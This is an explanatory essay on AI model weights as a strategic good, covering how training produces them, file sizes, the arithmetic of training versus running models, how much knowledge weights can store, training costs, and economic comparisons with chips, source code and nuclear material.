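# AI model weights as a strategic good: how a finished file carries capability without the computers that made it

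## What model weights are and how training produces them

Model weights are the numbers that a neural network, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and most other current AI systems, has after training. Together with the network's architecture, they determine what the network does. Finding these numbers can occupy a very large computing cluster for months, but the result is an ordinary file that anyone who obtains it can copy. Governments already restrict sales of the chips used for training. Finished weights are a less familiar kind of good, and governments have to decide whether to guard them, share them or try to obtain someone else's.

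The basic idea does not need a neural network. Take a million flats and, for each one, its floor area and monthly rent. Plot them, and draw the straight line that comes closest to the points:

rent = a × area + b

"Closest" means that a and b are the pair that makes the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual rents as small as possible. If area is in tens of square metres, rent is in hundreds of euros, and the best pair is a = 1.2 and b = 3, the predicted rent of a 50-square-metre flat is 1.2 × 5 + 3 = 9, or 900 euros.

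Deleting the million points doesn't affect the prediction. Someone who never saw any of the flats and doesn't know how to fit a line can make it just as well, with one multiplication and one addition. Everything that collecting the data and fitting the line contributed to the prediction is in two numbers that can be written on a scrap of paper.

The holder of the scrap of paper cannot use its two numbers to recover the million points, or to find out whether the person who did the fitting left out furnished flats. When rents move next year, the old a and b are no help in finding the new ones. Someone who holds a language model's weights faces much the same limits, though large networks do memorise some passages of their training text, so some of it may be recoverable.

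### From two numbers to trillions

The a and b above are the line's parameters. Strictly speaking, only a is a weight, because it multiplies the input, but in AI "weights" usually means all the learned parameters.

A language model does the same kind of job as the line, but its input is text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. The model then computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. To write, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, according to its model card, *Kimi K3*.

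Each token enters the model as a list of numbers, which passes through a series of layers to produce the output. Each layer multiplies the numbers by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function to the sums and passes the new list to the next layer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a network of "neurons" in which each weight is the strength of one connection. In its example of an image model, the first layers may come to detect edges, and deeper layers combine edges into faces or objects. Most leading models use a design called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism lets the computation for one token draw on other relevant tokens.

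A model's architecture specifies how many layers it has, how wide they are, and what order they come in. This determines how many weights there are and where each one goes, but not their values.

Parameters are easy to count in a very small model. *microgpt* (2026), by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is a single file of 200 lines of Python that trains and runs a miniature language model on people's first names, one letter at a time. The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026), a summary of the project, gives the model's dimensions as 27 tokens (the 26 letters and one marker for the edge of a name), one layer, lists of 16 numbers, and 4,192 parameters in all. Representing 27 tokens by 16 numbers each takes 432 parameters, and representing 16 possible positions in a name the same way takes 256. Attention takes 1,024, the rest of the layer takes 2,048, and turning the final list of 16 numbers back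 into 27 scores takes another 432.

Kimi K3 has 93 layers and 2.8 trillion parameters, and works on lists of 7,168 numbers. Most of its layers contain 896 alternative blocks of weights, called experts, from which the model selects 16 for each token. It therefore uses about 104 billion parameters per token, under 4 per cent of the total. The selection changes from token to token, so the file has to contain every expert.

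### One step of training

A formula directly gives the best a and b for a straight line, but no such formula exists for a neural network. Training therefore starts from random weights and improves them a little at a time by repeating one step.

First, the model predicts what comes next. Given the letters "emm", microgpt computes a probability for each of 27 possibilities. With random weights, these probabilities are all close to 1 in 27.

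Next the program measures the error, which engineers call the loss. If p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, the loss is −ln p. The loss is zero for a perfect prediction, where p = 1, and about 3.3 when the model spreads its probability evenly over 27 tokens.

Then it computes the gradient of each weight, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly and everything else stayed the same. Backpropagation computes every gradient in one pass by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards from the loss through the layers. Testing trillions of weights one at a time would be hopelessly slow.

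Last, the program moves each weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Suppose the current guess is a = 1 and b = 1, and the next example is a flat with area 5 and rent 9. The prediction is 1 × 5 + 1 = 6, which is 3 too low, so the squared error is 9. The gradient of that error is −30 for a and −6 for b. With a learning rate of 0.01, a rises to 1.3 and b to 1.06. The new prediction is 7.56, and the squared error drops to about 2.1.

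That step helped with one flat and may have hurt with others, so a single step does little to improve the model overall. Microgpt takes 1,000 steps, each on one name from a list of 32,000. Its update rule, Adam, refines the one above by adapting the size of each weight's step to that weight's recent gradients. Over the run, the loss falls from about 3.3 to 2.37, which means the typical probability the model gives the right letter rises from 1 in 27 to about 1 in 11. That is enough for the model to produce strings that look like names.

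Karpathy writes of the 200 lines that "Everything else is just efficiency." This is a fair description of the algorithm, since a frontier model is trained with the same loop. But it would be a poor guide to policy, because efficiency determines whether training takes two months or several lifetimes, and it accounts for a good part of the difference between developers.

A model learns rules of grammar and facts about chemistry without anyone writing them in, because adjustments to the weights that happen to capture them lower the loss and are kept. What the model learns is spread across the weights in a form that people can use long before they can interpret it.

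### Pretraining, post-training and what goes into them

Developers run this loop in two main phases. In pretraining, the model processes a very large and varied body of text, often with images, and becomes a "base model" with broad knowledge but little tendency to follow instructions. According to Bengio and colleagues, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators, the chips built for this kind of arithmetic.

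Post-training then makes the base model useful. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training it on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and the updates make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of whether the answer is right.

Post-training used to make only light adjustments to a model, but it increasingly does more. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out 99 days after K3. According to *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (虎嗅网, 2026), a report by the Chinese business site Huxiu, Moonshot kept the 2.8 trillion parameters, did no new pretraining, and put far more computing power into post-training, chiefly reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields of work. The model's score on a composite index from the testing firm Artificial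 Analysis rose from about 44 to about 55. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that Moonshot also replaced some of the attention layers with a kind that needs less computation. Most of the gain still presumably came from better values for the same number of weights, so the size of a file is a weak guide to what the model in it can do.

Both phases use compute, data and algorithms. Compute is the quantity of arithmetic, which engineers count in FLOP (one FLOP is a single operation on decimal numbers). The algorithms are the architecture, the update rule and the many techniques that make training stable and efficient. Bengio and colleagues list specialised labour instead of algorithms, which is much the same thing, since specialists develop the techniques.

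Compute, data and algorithmic insights can partly substitute for one another. Moonshot AI credits K3's new architecture with an improvement of roughly 2.5 times in "overall scaling efficiency" over its earlier K2. If that figure is right, the same result would now take about two-fifths of the compute. Algorithmic insights like these exist apart from any finished model and let whoever has them build the next one. Training combines all three inputs inseparably in the weights, so someone with a copy benefits from the compute, the data and the techniques without having any of them.

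### What is in a model folder

Developers usually publish models on Hugging Face, a website that hosts them for download. A complete copy of Moonshot AI's K3 there is listed as containing 118 files and taking up 1.56 terabytes. Nearly all of that is weights, which Moonshot split into 96 numbered files, most about 17 gigabytes each.

The large files can't be used without some very small ones stored beside them. A 7-kilobyte configuration file records the architecture's settings, so that software can rebuild the network and put every weight in its place. A few short Python scripts handle tasks such as preparing images. The tokenizer, which converts text to tokens and back, is also small. Its main file takes 2.8 megabytes in the folder for an earlier model, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.7 Code*.

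The release does not include the training data. The chipmaker NVIDIA, which offers K3 on its own platform, lists as undisclosed both the amount of text and images used for training and how Moonshot AI collected and labelled them. Moonshot's licence grants rights over weights, configuration files, code and documentation, with no mention of data.

A folder like this normally also lacks the full training code and the records of which designs the developer tried, which ones failed, and how engineers rescued runs that went wrong partway through. Moonshot released more than most developers do. *Kimi K3正式开源* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that the company published a technical report and three pieces of its computing infrastructure alongside the weights, including a communication library for models with many experts and a system of test environments for training agents. An engineer could learn a good deal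 from these, but they fall well short of full instructions for reproducing the model. The weights let users run and change a model, but they cannot rebuild it from scratch without its training code and data, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out.

### How large the files are

The size of a weight file follows from a simple formula:

file size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

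Developers commonly train with 16 bits, or 2 bytes, for each weight, and many then store the finished weights with fewer bits. The largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. Storing them takes 810 gigabytes at 2 bytes each, or about 203 gigabytes at 4 bits (half a byte) each.

The largest open-weight models of late 2026 are about seven times bigger. Moonshot's K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the company described it at launch as the largest open-weight system in the world, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists the same number of parameters for K3's successor.

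| Model | Parameters | Bits per parameter | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted line | 2 | 16 | 4 bytes |
| microgpt | 4,192 | 16 | about 8 kilobytes |
| 405-billion-parameter model | 405 billion | 16 | 810 gigabytes |
| 405-billion-parameter model | 405 billion | 4 | about 203 gigabytes |
| Kimi K3, by the formula | 2.8 trillion | 16 | 5.6 terabytes |
| Kimi K3, by the formula | 2.8 trillion | 4 | 1.4 terabytes |
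| Kimi K3, actual folder | 2.8 trillion | about 4.5 | 1.56 terabytes |

The 5.6-terabyte figure for K3 is hypothetical, since Moonshot released the model in a 4-bit format called MXFP4. The actual folder is about 11 per cent larger than the formula predicts for 4 bits. Part of the difference arises because every block of 32 weights in this format shares an extra 8-bit scaling factor, which raises the average to 4.25 bits per weight. The rest probably comes from parts of the network that Moonshot left at higher precision and from rounding in the "2.8 trillion" figure. The folder fits on a single two-terabyte portable drive, though running the model takes far more hardware.

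### Access to a model and ways of changing it

An open-weight model is one whose weight file anyone may download. The term is narrower than "open source", which traditionally promises the code and data as well. An open-weight licence can still set conditions. K3's, for example, requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to models and take in more than 20 million dollars in a year. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the file to itself and gives customers hosted access, which means that they send requests over a network, through an app or a programming interface, and receive answers while the weights stay on the provider's machines. Developers can also offer hosted access to open-weight models, as Moonshot does.

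Someone who has the file can alter the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further at a small fraction of the original cost. Fine-tuning can add a speciality, such as reading X-rays, or remove the safeguards that the developer trained in.

Quantisation means storing each weight with fewer bits. It shrinks the file but lowers the model's quality somewhat, because a 4-bit number can take only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number. To limit this loss, Moonshot simulated the coarser numbers during post-training, so that K3's weights adapted to them before release.

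Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher", so that the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities in its own separate set of weights. Since the method needs only the teacher's outputs, hosted access to the teacher can be enough, without a copy of its weight file.

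## Why the finished file works without the computers that made it

During training, a computing cluster searches for parameter settings that make a model produce good text. These are rare: a model with 405 billion parameters has a vast number of possible settings, and almost all of them produce gibberish. When the search ends, the developer saves the numbers it found. Those numbers then work on any machine that can do the multiplications, just as the two numbers from the rent example work for someone who never saw a flat. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), a paper on protecting models in shared data centres, says that weights hold a developer's investment "in a compact, executable form". Two short formulas show how much less computation it takes to run a model than to train it.

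### The arithmetic of training and running

When a model runs, each weight multiplies one incoming number, and the product is added to a sum. That makes two operations per weight, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP to process one token. The number is the same whether the model is reading a token of the question or writing one of the answer.

Training on a token begins with the same 2N operations, because the model first has to make its prediction. Backpropagation then works backwards through the layers and has two jobs in each one. It computes how the loss changes with every weight, which the update needs, and how the loss changes with every number that entered the layer, which the layer before needs. Each job takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight. The backward pass therefore costs 4N, and the total is 6N for each token. With D tokens of training text:

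training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

running FLOP ≈ 2 × N × tokens processed

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) sets out this count and states what it omits. The main omission is the work of comparing tokens with one another in the attention mechanism, which grows with the length of the text the model has in view. For a model of the standard design analysed in the paper that works on lists of 10,000 numbers, this work adds about 7 per cent with 8,000 tokens in view. With a million tokens in view, it would be eight times as large as everything the formula counts, so developers of long-context models redesign attention to avoid it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that with such a redesign, its larger model needs 27 per cent of the arithmetic per token that its predecessor needed at a million tokens.

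Meta's Llama 3.1 405B makes a good worked example. It is well behind today's best models, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the figures that developers of closed-weight models usually keep to themselves. Meta trained 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That matches the total Meta reports. An answer of 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words, takes far less:

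2 × 405 billion × 1,000 ≈ 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP

The training run took about 47 billion times as much arithmetic as the answer. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023), a survey that its authors have since extended to later models, lists the run at 30.84 million chip-hours on 16,000 of NVIDIA's H100 accelerators. That is about 80 days for the cluster, and a single chip would have needed some 3,500 years. At the speed these figures imply, one chip could do the arithmetic for the 1,000-token answer in about two and a half seconds. (The file is too big for one chip's memory, so a real installation needs several.)

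Training a model of any size takes as much arithmetic as running it on three times as many tokens as it was trained on, because dividing the first formula by 2N leaves 3D. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 47 trillion tokens.

The enormous gap between training and use in the 3D result comes from the number of training tokens. Per token, training takes only three times as much arithmetic as use, and it involves no exotic kind of computation. Someone who obtains the file and generates a million answers of 1,000 tokens each has processed a billion tokens, which takes about one part in 47,000 of the developer's training arithmetic. A company that processes a trillion tokens a day would match the training run in 47 days. So a copy spares a small user nearly the whole computing bill, while a firm with hundreds of millions of customers would still face a very large one. Running models is a large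 expense for Anthropic, for example. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing and finances, estimates that Anthropic spent about 4.1 billion dollars on training its models in 2025 and 2.7 billion on running them.

Developers can also spend more on training so that the model is cheaper to use. Meta trained its smaller Llama models on far more text than was efficient for their size, because this gave better models at the same running cost. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the 6ND formula to published models, including 3-billion-parameter models trained on 1 trillion to 15 trillion tokens. Their files are about the same size and cost about the same to run, but the longest training run took fifteen times as much arithmetic as the shortest. The developer pays for the longer run once, and everyone who later has the file gets a better model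 for the same electricity.

### Models that use only some of their weights

Llama 3.1 405B uses every weight for every token. Most of the largest open-weight models, including Moonshot's K3, are now mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their experts at a time. For these models, N has to stand for two different numbers, because the amount of arithmetic depends on the parameters used per token, while the size of the file depends on all the parameters.

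DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger model in DeepSeek's report, shows how far apart the two can be.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the file | 405 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Parameters used per token | 405 billion | 49 billion |
| Pretraining tokens (D) | 15.6 trillion | 33 trillion |
| Training arithmetic (6ND) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 1,000-token answer | 8.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP | 9.8 × 10¹³ FLOP |
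| Tokens of use that equal training (3D) | 47 trillion | 99 trillion |

The newer model has four times the parameters and was trained on twice as much text, but its training used about a quarter of the arithmetic. If every token had passed through every weight, training would have taken about 33 times as much arithmetic as it did. The 3D result still holds because the smaller N appears in both formulas and cancels.

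The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same choice in a project with fixed computing resources, the South Korean government's programme for a "sovereign" AI model. The designers had about 70 days on 512 NVIDIA B200 accelerators and calculated from that how much arithmetic they could do. They raised the number of experts from 192 in the previous version to 256, which enlarged the model to 688 billion parameters, but kept the number of parameters used per token at 33 billion. The added experts make the file larger and require almost no extra arithmetic, which would make little sense if experts that sit idle for most tokens held nothing useful.

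### How much the weights can store

Researchers can't search a weight file for a word like "Paris", so they find out how much knowledge such files can hold by training models on invented data. Because they generate the data at random, they know exactly how many bits of information it contains, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people, each with a name, birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and city of work. A program drew the values at random (except the city of work, which followed from the employer), so a model could not guess them from any pattern. Specifying one birth city out of 200 takes 7.6 bits, and a whole record takes about 48 bits, not counting the name. The researchers turned the records into ordinary sentences, trained models of many sizes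 on them, and used each model's remaining errors to calculate the smallest number of bits it must have stored.

The models stored about 2 bits per parameter across a wide range of sizes and shapes, provided that each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. At that rate, the facts about one invented person take up about 24 weights. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the models stored 1 bit per parameter. They had also learned more than the sentences themselves, since they could answer direct questions such as when a given person was born.

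At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain. That figure is a ceiling because it assumes the model sees every fact 1,000 times and has little else to learn, conditions that real training text does not meet.

They also tested a mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts. It used under 9 per cent of its parameters at a time but stored only 1.3 times less knowledge than an ordinary model of the same total size, so the idle experts hold knowledge too. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found the same in real models by asking them 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity. Across 93 open-weight models, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count. Among the mixture-of-experts models, total parameter count accounted for 67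 per cent of the variation in scores, while the number of parameters used per token accounted for only 41 per cent.

Li also found that newer models of a given size did no better on these questions than older ones, although they reason far better. Li's explanation is that skills can be compressed but obscure facts can't. A better training method can teach a model arithmetic with fewer weights, but no method lets it deduce the year a minor museum opened. This seems right, and it helps explain why developers keep building larger models even as small ones improve.

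*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models can store by training them on sequences of random tokens instead of text, so that there was nothing to learn except the sequences. A model that has memorised a sequence predicts it well, which allows the sequence to be encoded in fewer bits. The researchers counted the bits saved as the amount memorised. As they enlarged the dataset, this amount rose until it reached a ceiling of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32 bits per weight instead of 16 doubled the size of the file but raised the average amount memorised only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

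These constants vary between experiments. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data test on its own small transformers and got about 0.8 bits per parameter. It measured how much the models held at the end of training rather than at their peak, which may account for part of the gap.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, tuned everything they could to find the smallest model that could learn a set of random facts without error in up to 40,000 passes over the data. On their larger sets, of 1,560 to 49,920 facts, they measured between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter.

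Their headline finding is that the network's width needed to grow only with the logarithm of the number of facts, but the size of the whole file still rises roughly in proportion to its content. A slightly wider network could hold vastly more facts, but every entity had its own token and every token had its own row of parameters, so the table of tokens grew in step with the data. In the largest test, that table had some 316,000 parameters, or 99 per cent of the model, while the network's single layer had about 4,600.

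All these experiments used artificial data, and most used very small models. The models Morris and colleagues used to establish their figure of 3.6 bits per parameter have fewer than 7 million parameters. "A few bits per parameter" is a fair summary for a frontier model, but it is an extrapolation.

Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding weights to 8 bits after training lost none of the stored knowledge, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. The loss is probably smaller for a compact release such as K3, because Moonshot prepared it for 4-bit weights during post-training.

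### Where a fact sits in the network

Li summarises the main results of research into which weights hold which facts. Geva and colleagues (2021) found that the feed-forward blocks, which make up most of each layer apart from attention, work rather like a lookup table. One set of weights responds to a pattern in the incoming numbers, and a second set adds numbers that make certain output tokens more likely. Dai and colleagues (2022) traced individual facts to small groups of "knowledge neurons" in these blocks.

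Meng and colleagues (2022) located facts in language models by intervening while the models ran. They gave a model an unfinished sentence about a known subject and scrambled the numbers that represented the subject, so that the model completed the sentence incorrectly. Then they restored the original internal numbers one place at a time. If this brought back the right answer, the computation at that place evidently mattered for recalling the fact. In the models they studied, these places clustered in the feed-forward blocks of the middle layers. They could make a model answer as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome by changing the weights of one such block.

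A successful edit proves that the edited weights can control the answer, but it is weaker evidence that the fact is stored only there. The same weights also take part in many other computations. Facts are easier to locate than skills. Nobody has found where the ability to debug a large program is stored, and it very likely isn't in a single place.

### Why the file is not a copy of the training text

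The file is too small to hold a compressed copy of the model's training text, so such a copy can't explain how much the model knows. Meta's tokenizer averages 3.94 characters per token on English, so the 15.6 trillion training tokens are roughly 61 terabytes of plain text. The weights take up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each, about one seventy-sixth as much. Even if compression shrank the text tenfold, it would still be more than seven times the size of the file.

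The gap is even wider at the 3.6 bits per parameter found in the storage experiments. At that rate, the model could memorise about 180 gigabytes, or less than a tenth of a bit per training token.

Because the weights have so little room, training favours whatever lowers the loss most often. A fact that appears on 10,000 web pages influences the weights 10,000 times as often as a remark that appears once. Training favours general rules even more, because a rule for forming English plurals helps with millions of predictions and takes few weights. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised particular passages until their capacity was full. With more data than that, the models retained less about particular passages and relied more on reusable patterns. The researchers predict that most modern models have been trained on too much text for anyone to tell reliably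 whether an average passage was part of it. Passages that occur very often are the exception, and models can reproduce some of them word for word.

### How the rest of the work ends up in the same numbers

The 6ND formula counts training operations, regardless of what they are performed on. By this formula, two runs with the same number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D) require the same compute, but they can produce models of very different quality. The difference comes from work that is not recorded separately in the file.

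Much of that work concerns data. For Llama 3, Meta removed duplicate pages, near-duplicate documents and any line that appeared more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents. It used its previous model, Llama 2, to label sample pages by whether they met a written standard of quality, then trained small, fast classifiers on those labels to score the rest. To choose the proportions of each kind of data, it trained several small models on each candidate mix and used them to predict how a large model would perform. The final mix was about half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17 per cent code and 8 per cent text in languages other than English. Meta says its gains over earlier Llamas came mainly from better data and greater scale, with few changes to the architecture.

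Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much this cleaning matters. They mixed useful facts with junk text so that seven of every eight tokens were junk, and showed the model each useful fact 100 times. The model stored one-twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without the junk. Marking the useful passages with a special token raised that to half, because the model learned on its own which text was worth storing. A few decisions about data can therefore matter as much as a much larger cluster. The finished file doesn't contain the filters or the rejected pages, but its weights are better because of the filtering.

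Algorithmic work also ends up in the weights. DeepSeek trained V4 with an update rule called Muon, which it credits with faster and more stable training. The rule isn't used after training, so its contribution survives only as better values for the weights. Architectural improvements are a partial exception, because the user's software has to implement the new design, so anyone with a working copy can at least see what the design is.

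Post-training can combine the abilities of several models in one. DeepSeek first made separate specialists from its base model for fields such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and following instructions. Each specialist went through supervised fine-tuning on examples from its field, then reinforcement learning with its own scoring. DeepSeek then trained a single final model to imitate them all. The final model generated its own answers, the specialists computed their probabilities for each token, and the updates moved the final model's probabilities towards theirs. Learning from several specialists did not make the released file larger, and anyone who downloads it can use what they contributed without needing the specialists themselves.

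This also means that 6ND increasingly understates the arithmetic used to make a model. In reinforcement learning, the model first generates each answer, which takes 2N operations per token, and then trains on it, which takes another 6N. The total is at least 8N per training token, and more when the developer discards many of the answers. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens and the total in the table cover only pretraining.

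### What a frontier model costs to train

To turn arithmetic into money, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, use this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's peak FLOP per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours. Denain and Wu assume a price of 1.50 to 3 dollars per chip-hour, at which the training would cost between 46 and 93 million dollars. At the same rates, the two and a half seconds of chip time for a 1,000-token answer would cost at most a fifth of a cent, although real services pay more because they use each chip less efficiently than a training run does.

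Today's largest runs are well beyond this. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was the first model to pass 10²⁶ FLOP, in February 2025, and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's cost estimates up to July 2026, which put the most expensive run at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. These estimates are uncertain because they rely on outsiders' inferences about chips and running times. An earlier Epoch AI study projected that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. It also found that staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the cost of developing a model and energy for only 2 to 6 per cent, while most of the rest went on hardware.

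The final training run is the smaller part of a developer's computing bill. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about 5 billion dollars on computing for research and development in 2024, and that about a tenth of it went on the final runs for released models. The rest paid for trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs took about 23 per cent of MiniMax's 141 million dollars and about 12 per cent of Z.ai's 216 million. Three companies are a small sample and the error bars are wide, but the final run is clearly a minority of the spending in all three.

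Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from 433 million in all of 2023. This spending covers serving customers as well as research.

Someone with a copy of a frontier model avoids paying an amount somewhere between the cost of the final training run and the developer's whole research budget. For the leading American developers, that range runs from hundreds of millions of dollars to several billion. The cost of the final run is an underestimate because a newcomer who rented the same cluster for the same number of days would not know how to train the model on it. The whole research budget is an overestimate because part of it went into failed ideas and future models, and a latecomer can skip some experiments by watching what worked for others.

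### What the file cannot do for its holder

The file contains the weights that training produced, but not the means to repeat the training. Whoever holds the file can still adjust the weights with relatively little computation. Fine-tuning all the weights of Llama 3.1 405B on 100 million tokens takes about 1/156,000 of the arithmetic of the original training, because it uses far fewer tokens. The arithmetic per token is the same, at 6N operations, where N is the number of parameters.

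A copy of the file does not include the developer's training code or records of failed attempts, so it is not enough for building a better model from scratch. How much this missing know-how matters depends on how quickly the copied model falls behind newer ones. The holder also can't simply enlarge the file, because its values fit one architecture and a bigger network needs values that nobody has found yet.

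An existing model helps train the next one, as when Meta used Llama 2 to assess web pages for Llama 3's training data. But Meta also had the training code, the data, the records and the people who built Llama 2, and training the largest Llama 3 model still took almost 50 times as much computing as training the largest Llama 2 model.

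## How weights compare with chips, source code and nuclear material

A weight file costs a great deal to produce and almost nothing to copy. Economists worked out the implications of this decades before large language models existed, and their work is useful for assessing comparisons between AI models and goods that governments already know how to restrict or share.

| | AI chip | Training source code | Weight file | Weapons-grade uranium |
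|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one holder's use prevent another's? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Cost of one more | Tens of thousands of dollars | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | More ore and more enrichment |
| Size | One module, but frontier training takes tens of thousands | Kilobytes to megabytes | About 1.6 terabytes for Kimi K3 | Tens of kilograms per weapon |
| Possible producers | One company makes nearly all the best ones | Any skilled team | A handful at the frontier, more behind it | A small number of states |
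| Can a person read it? | Not applicable | Yes | No | Not applicable |
| Can anyone count or recall it? | Yes | No | Not once it has spread | Yes |
| What else does the user need? | Power, software and usually more chips | Data and a large training run | Enough chips to run it | A weapon design and the skill to build it |

### An expensive first copy

*Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) sorts goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use of it prevents anyone else's, and excludable if its owner can stop others from using it. Rivalry depends only on technology, but excludability also depends on the law. A loaf of bread is rival and excludable. Basic science is neither, which makes it a public good. Romer was mainly interested in designs, which are nonrival but which a company can often keep to itself for a while.

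In Romer's example, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a disk drive. With one factory and 100 workers, it makes 100,000 drives a year. To double its output, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can reuse the design. If the firm had also doubled its engineering time, it could have designed a drive that held 50% more data, and the two factories would have produced three times the original storage. Doubling every input more than doubles the output because any number of factories can use the same design.

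Romer contrasts a design with a person's ability to add, which is tied to one body: "Training the second person to add is as costly as training the first." Weights hold abilities acquired through training, as a person does, but they can be copied like a design. K3's 1.56 terabytes would take about three and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit connection, and the copy can do everything the original can.

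Whoever pays to design goods like this needs some way to charge more than the cost of making each additional copy. If competition pushed the price of a disk drive down to that cost, sales would pay for the factory and the workers but not the engineers who designed it. Developers of closed-weight models can charge more because they keep the file and sell hosted access. A developer that releases the file gives up much of this advantage, because any company with enough chips can then offer the same model for close to the cost of running it.

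Moonshot tries to keep part of the advantage through its licence. Its July 2025 terms for K2 asked the largest commercial users only to display the model's name, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, but the K3 licence requires larger companies that sell access to negotiate a separate agreement. Anthropic, which keeps its own weights closed, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" in July 2026. They are public goods in Romer's sense, except for whatever a licence still restricts.

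Epoch AI puts the economics of training a model once and running many copies into a formula. Let T be the computing spent on training a model and I the computing spent on running it. Twice as many running copies produce twice the output, so output is proportional to I. Within limits, a developer can also make up for less training by spending more on each answer. If dividing T by some factor x means multiplying I by x^c to get the same output, then:

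output ∝ I × T^c

Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. Suppose it is exactly 1, and a country has a hundredth of a leading developer's computing power for both training and running models. If the country trains its own model with equally good techniques, its output is 1/100 × 1/100, or a ten-thousandth of the developer's. With a copy of the developer's file, T is the same for both, so the country's output rises to a hundredth of the developer's, and its chips are a hundred times more productive than they were with its own model. The formula is only a rough guide, since the trade-off between training and running holds over a few orders of magnitude at most, and a weak model will fail at some tasks however long it runs.

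High fixed costs usually favour the largest producer. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) finds a strong tendency towards natural monopoly, meaning that one company could serve the whole market more cheaply than several. No such monopoly has formed so far. In a review of 2025, Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, counted four substantive providers of closed-weight models and far more providers of open-weight ones. The most likely reason is that several companies and their investors can afford the fixed cost, and each company hopes to have the best model next.

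Martens (2025), of the think tank Bruegel, describes a shift in spending from pretraining towards fine-tuning and towards letting models reason for longer before they answer. Only the shift towards longer reasoning reduces how much money a copy saves. The file contains the results of fine-tuning, so anyone who copies it gets them for free, but every holder has to pay for the reasoning each time the model answers.

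### Chips are in one place at a time

While a chip is working for one user, it can't do the same work for another. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of how governments could regulate AI through hardware, builds on this and lists four properties of chips that help regulators: large installations are easy to detect, owners can shut users out, anyone can count the chips and measure their speed, and very few companies can make them. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, for example, draws more than 25 megawatts, which is hard to hide.

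The figures in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) support this. The five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025. TSMC makes nearly all the leading-edge ones, mostly in Taiwan, and depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Huawei, which US export controls have cut off from TSMC, accounted for roughly 6 per cent of the chips in 2025.

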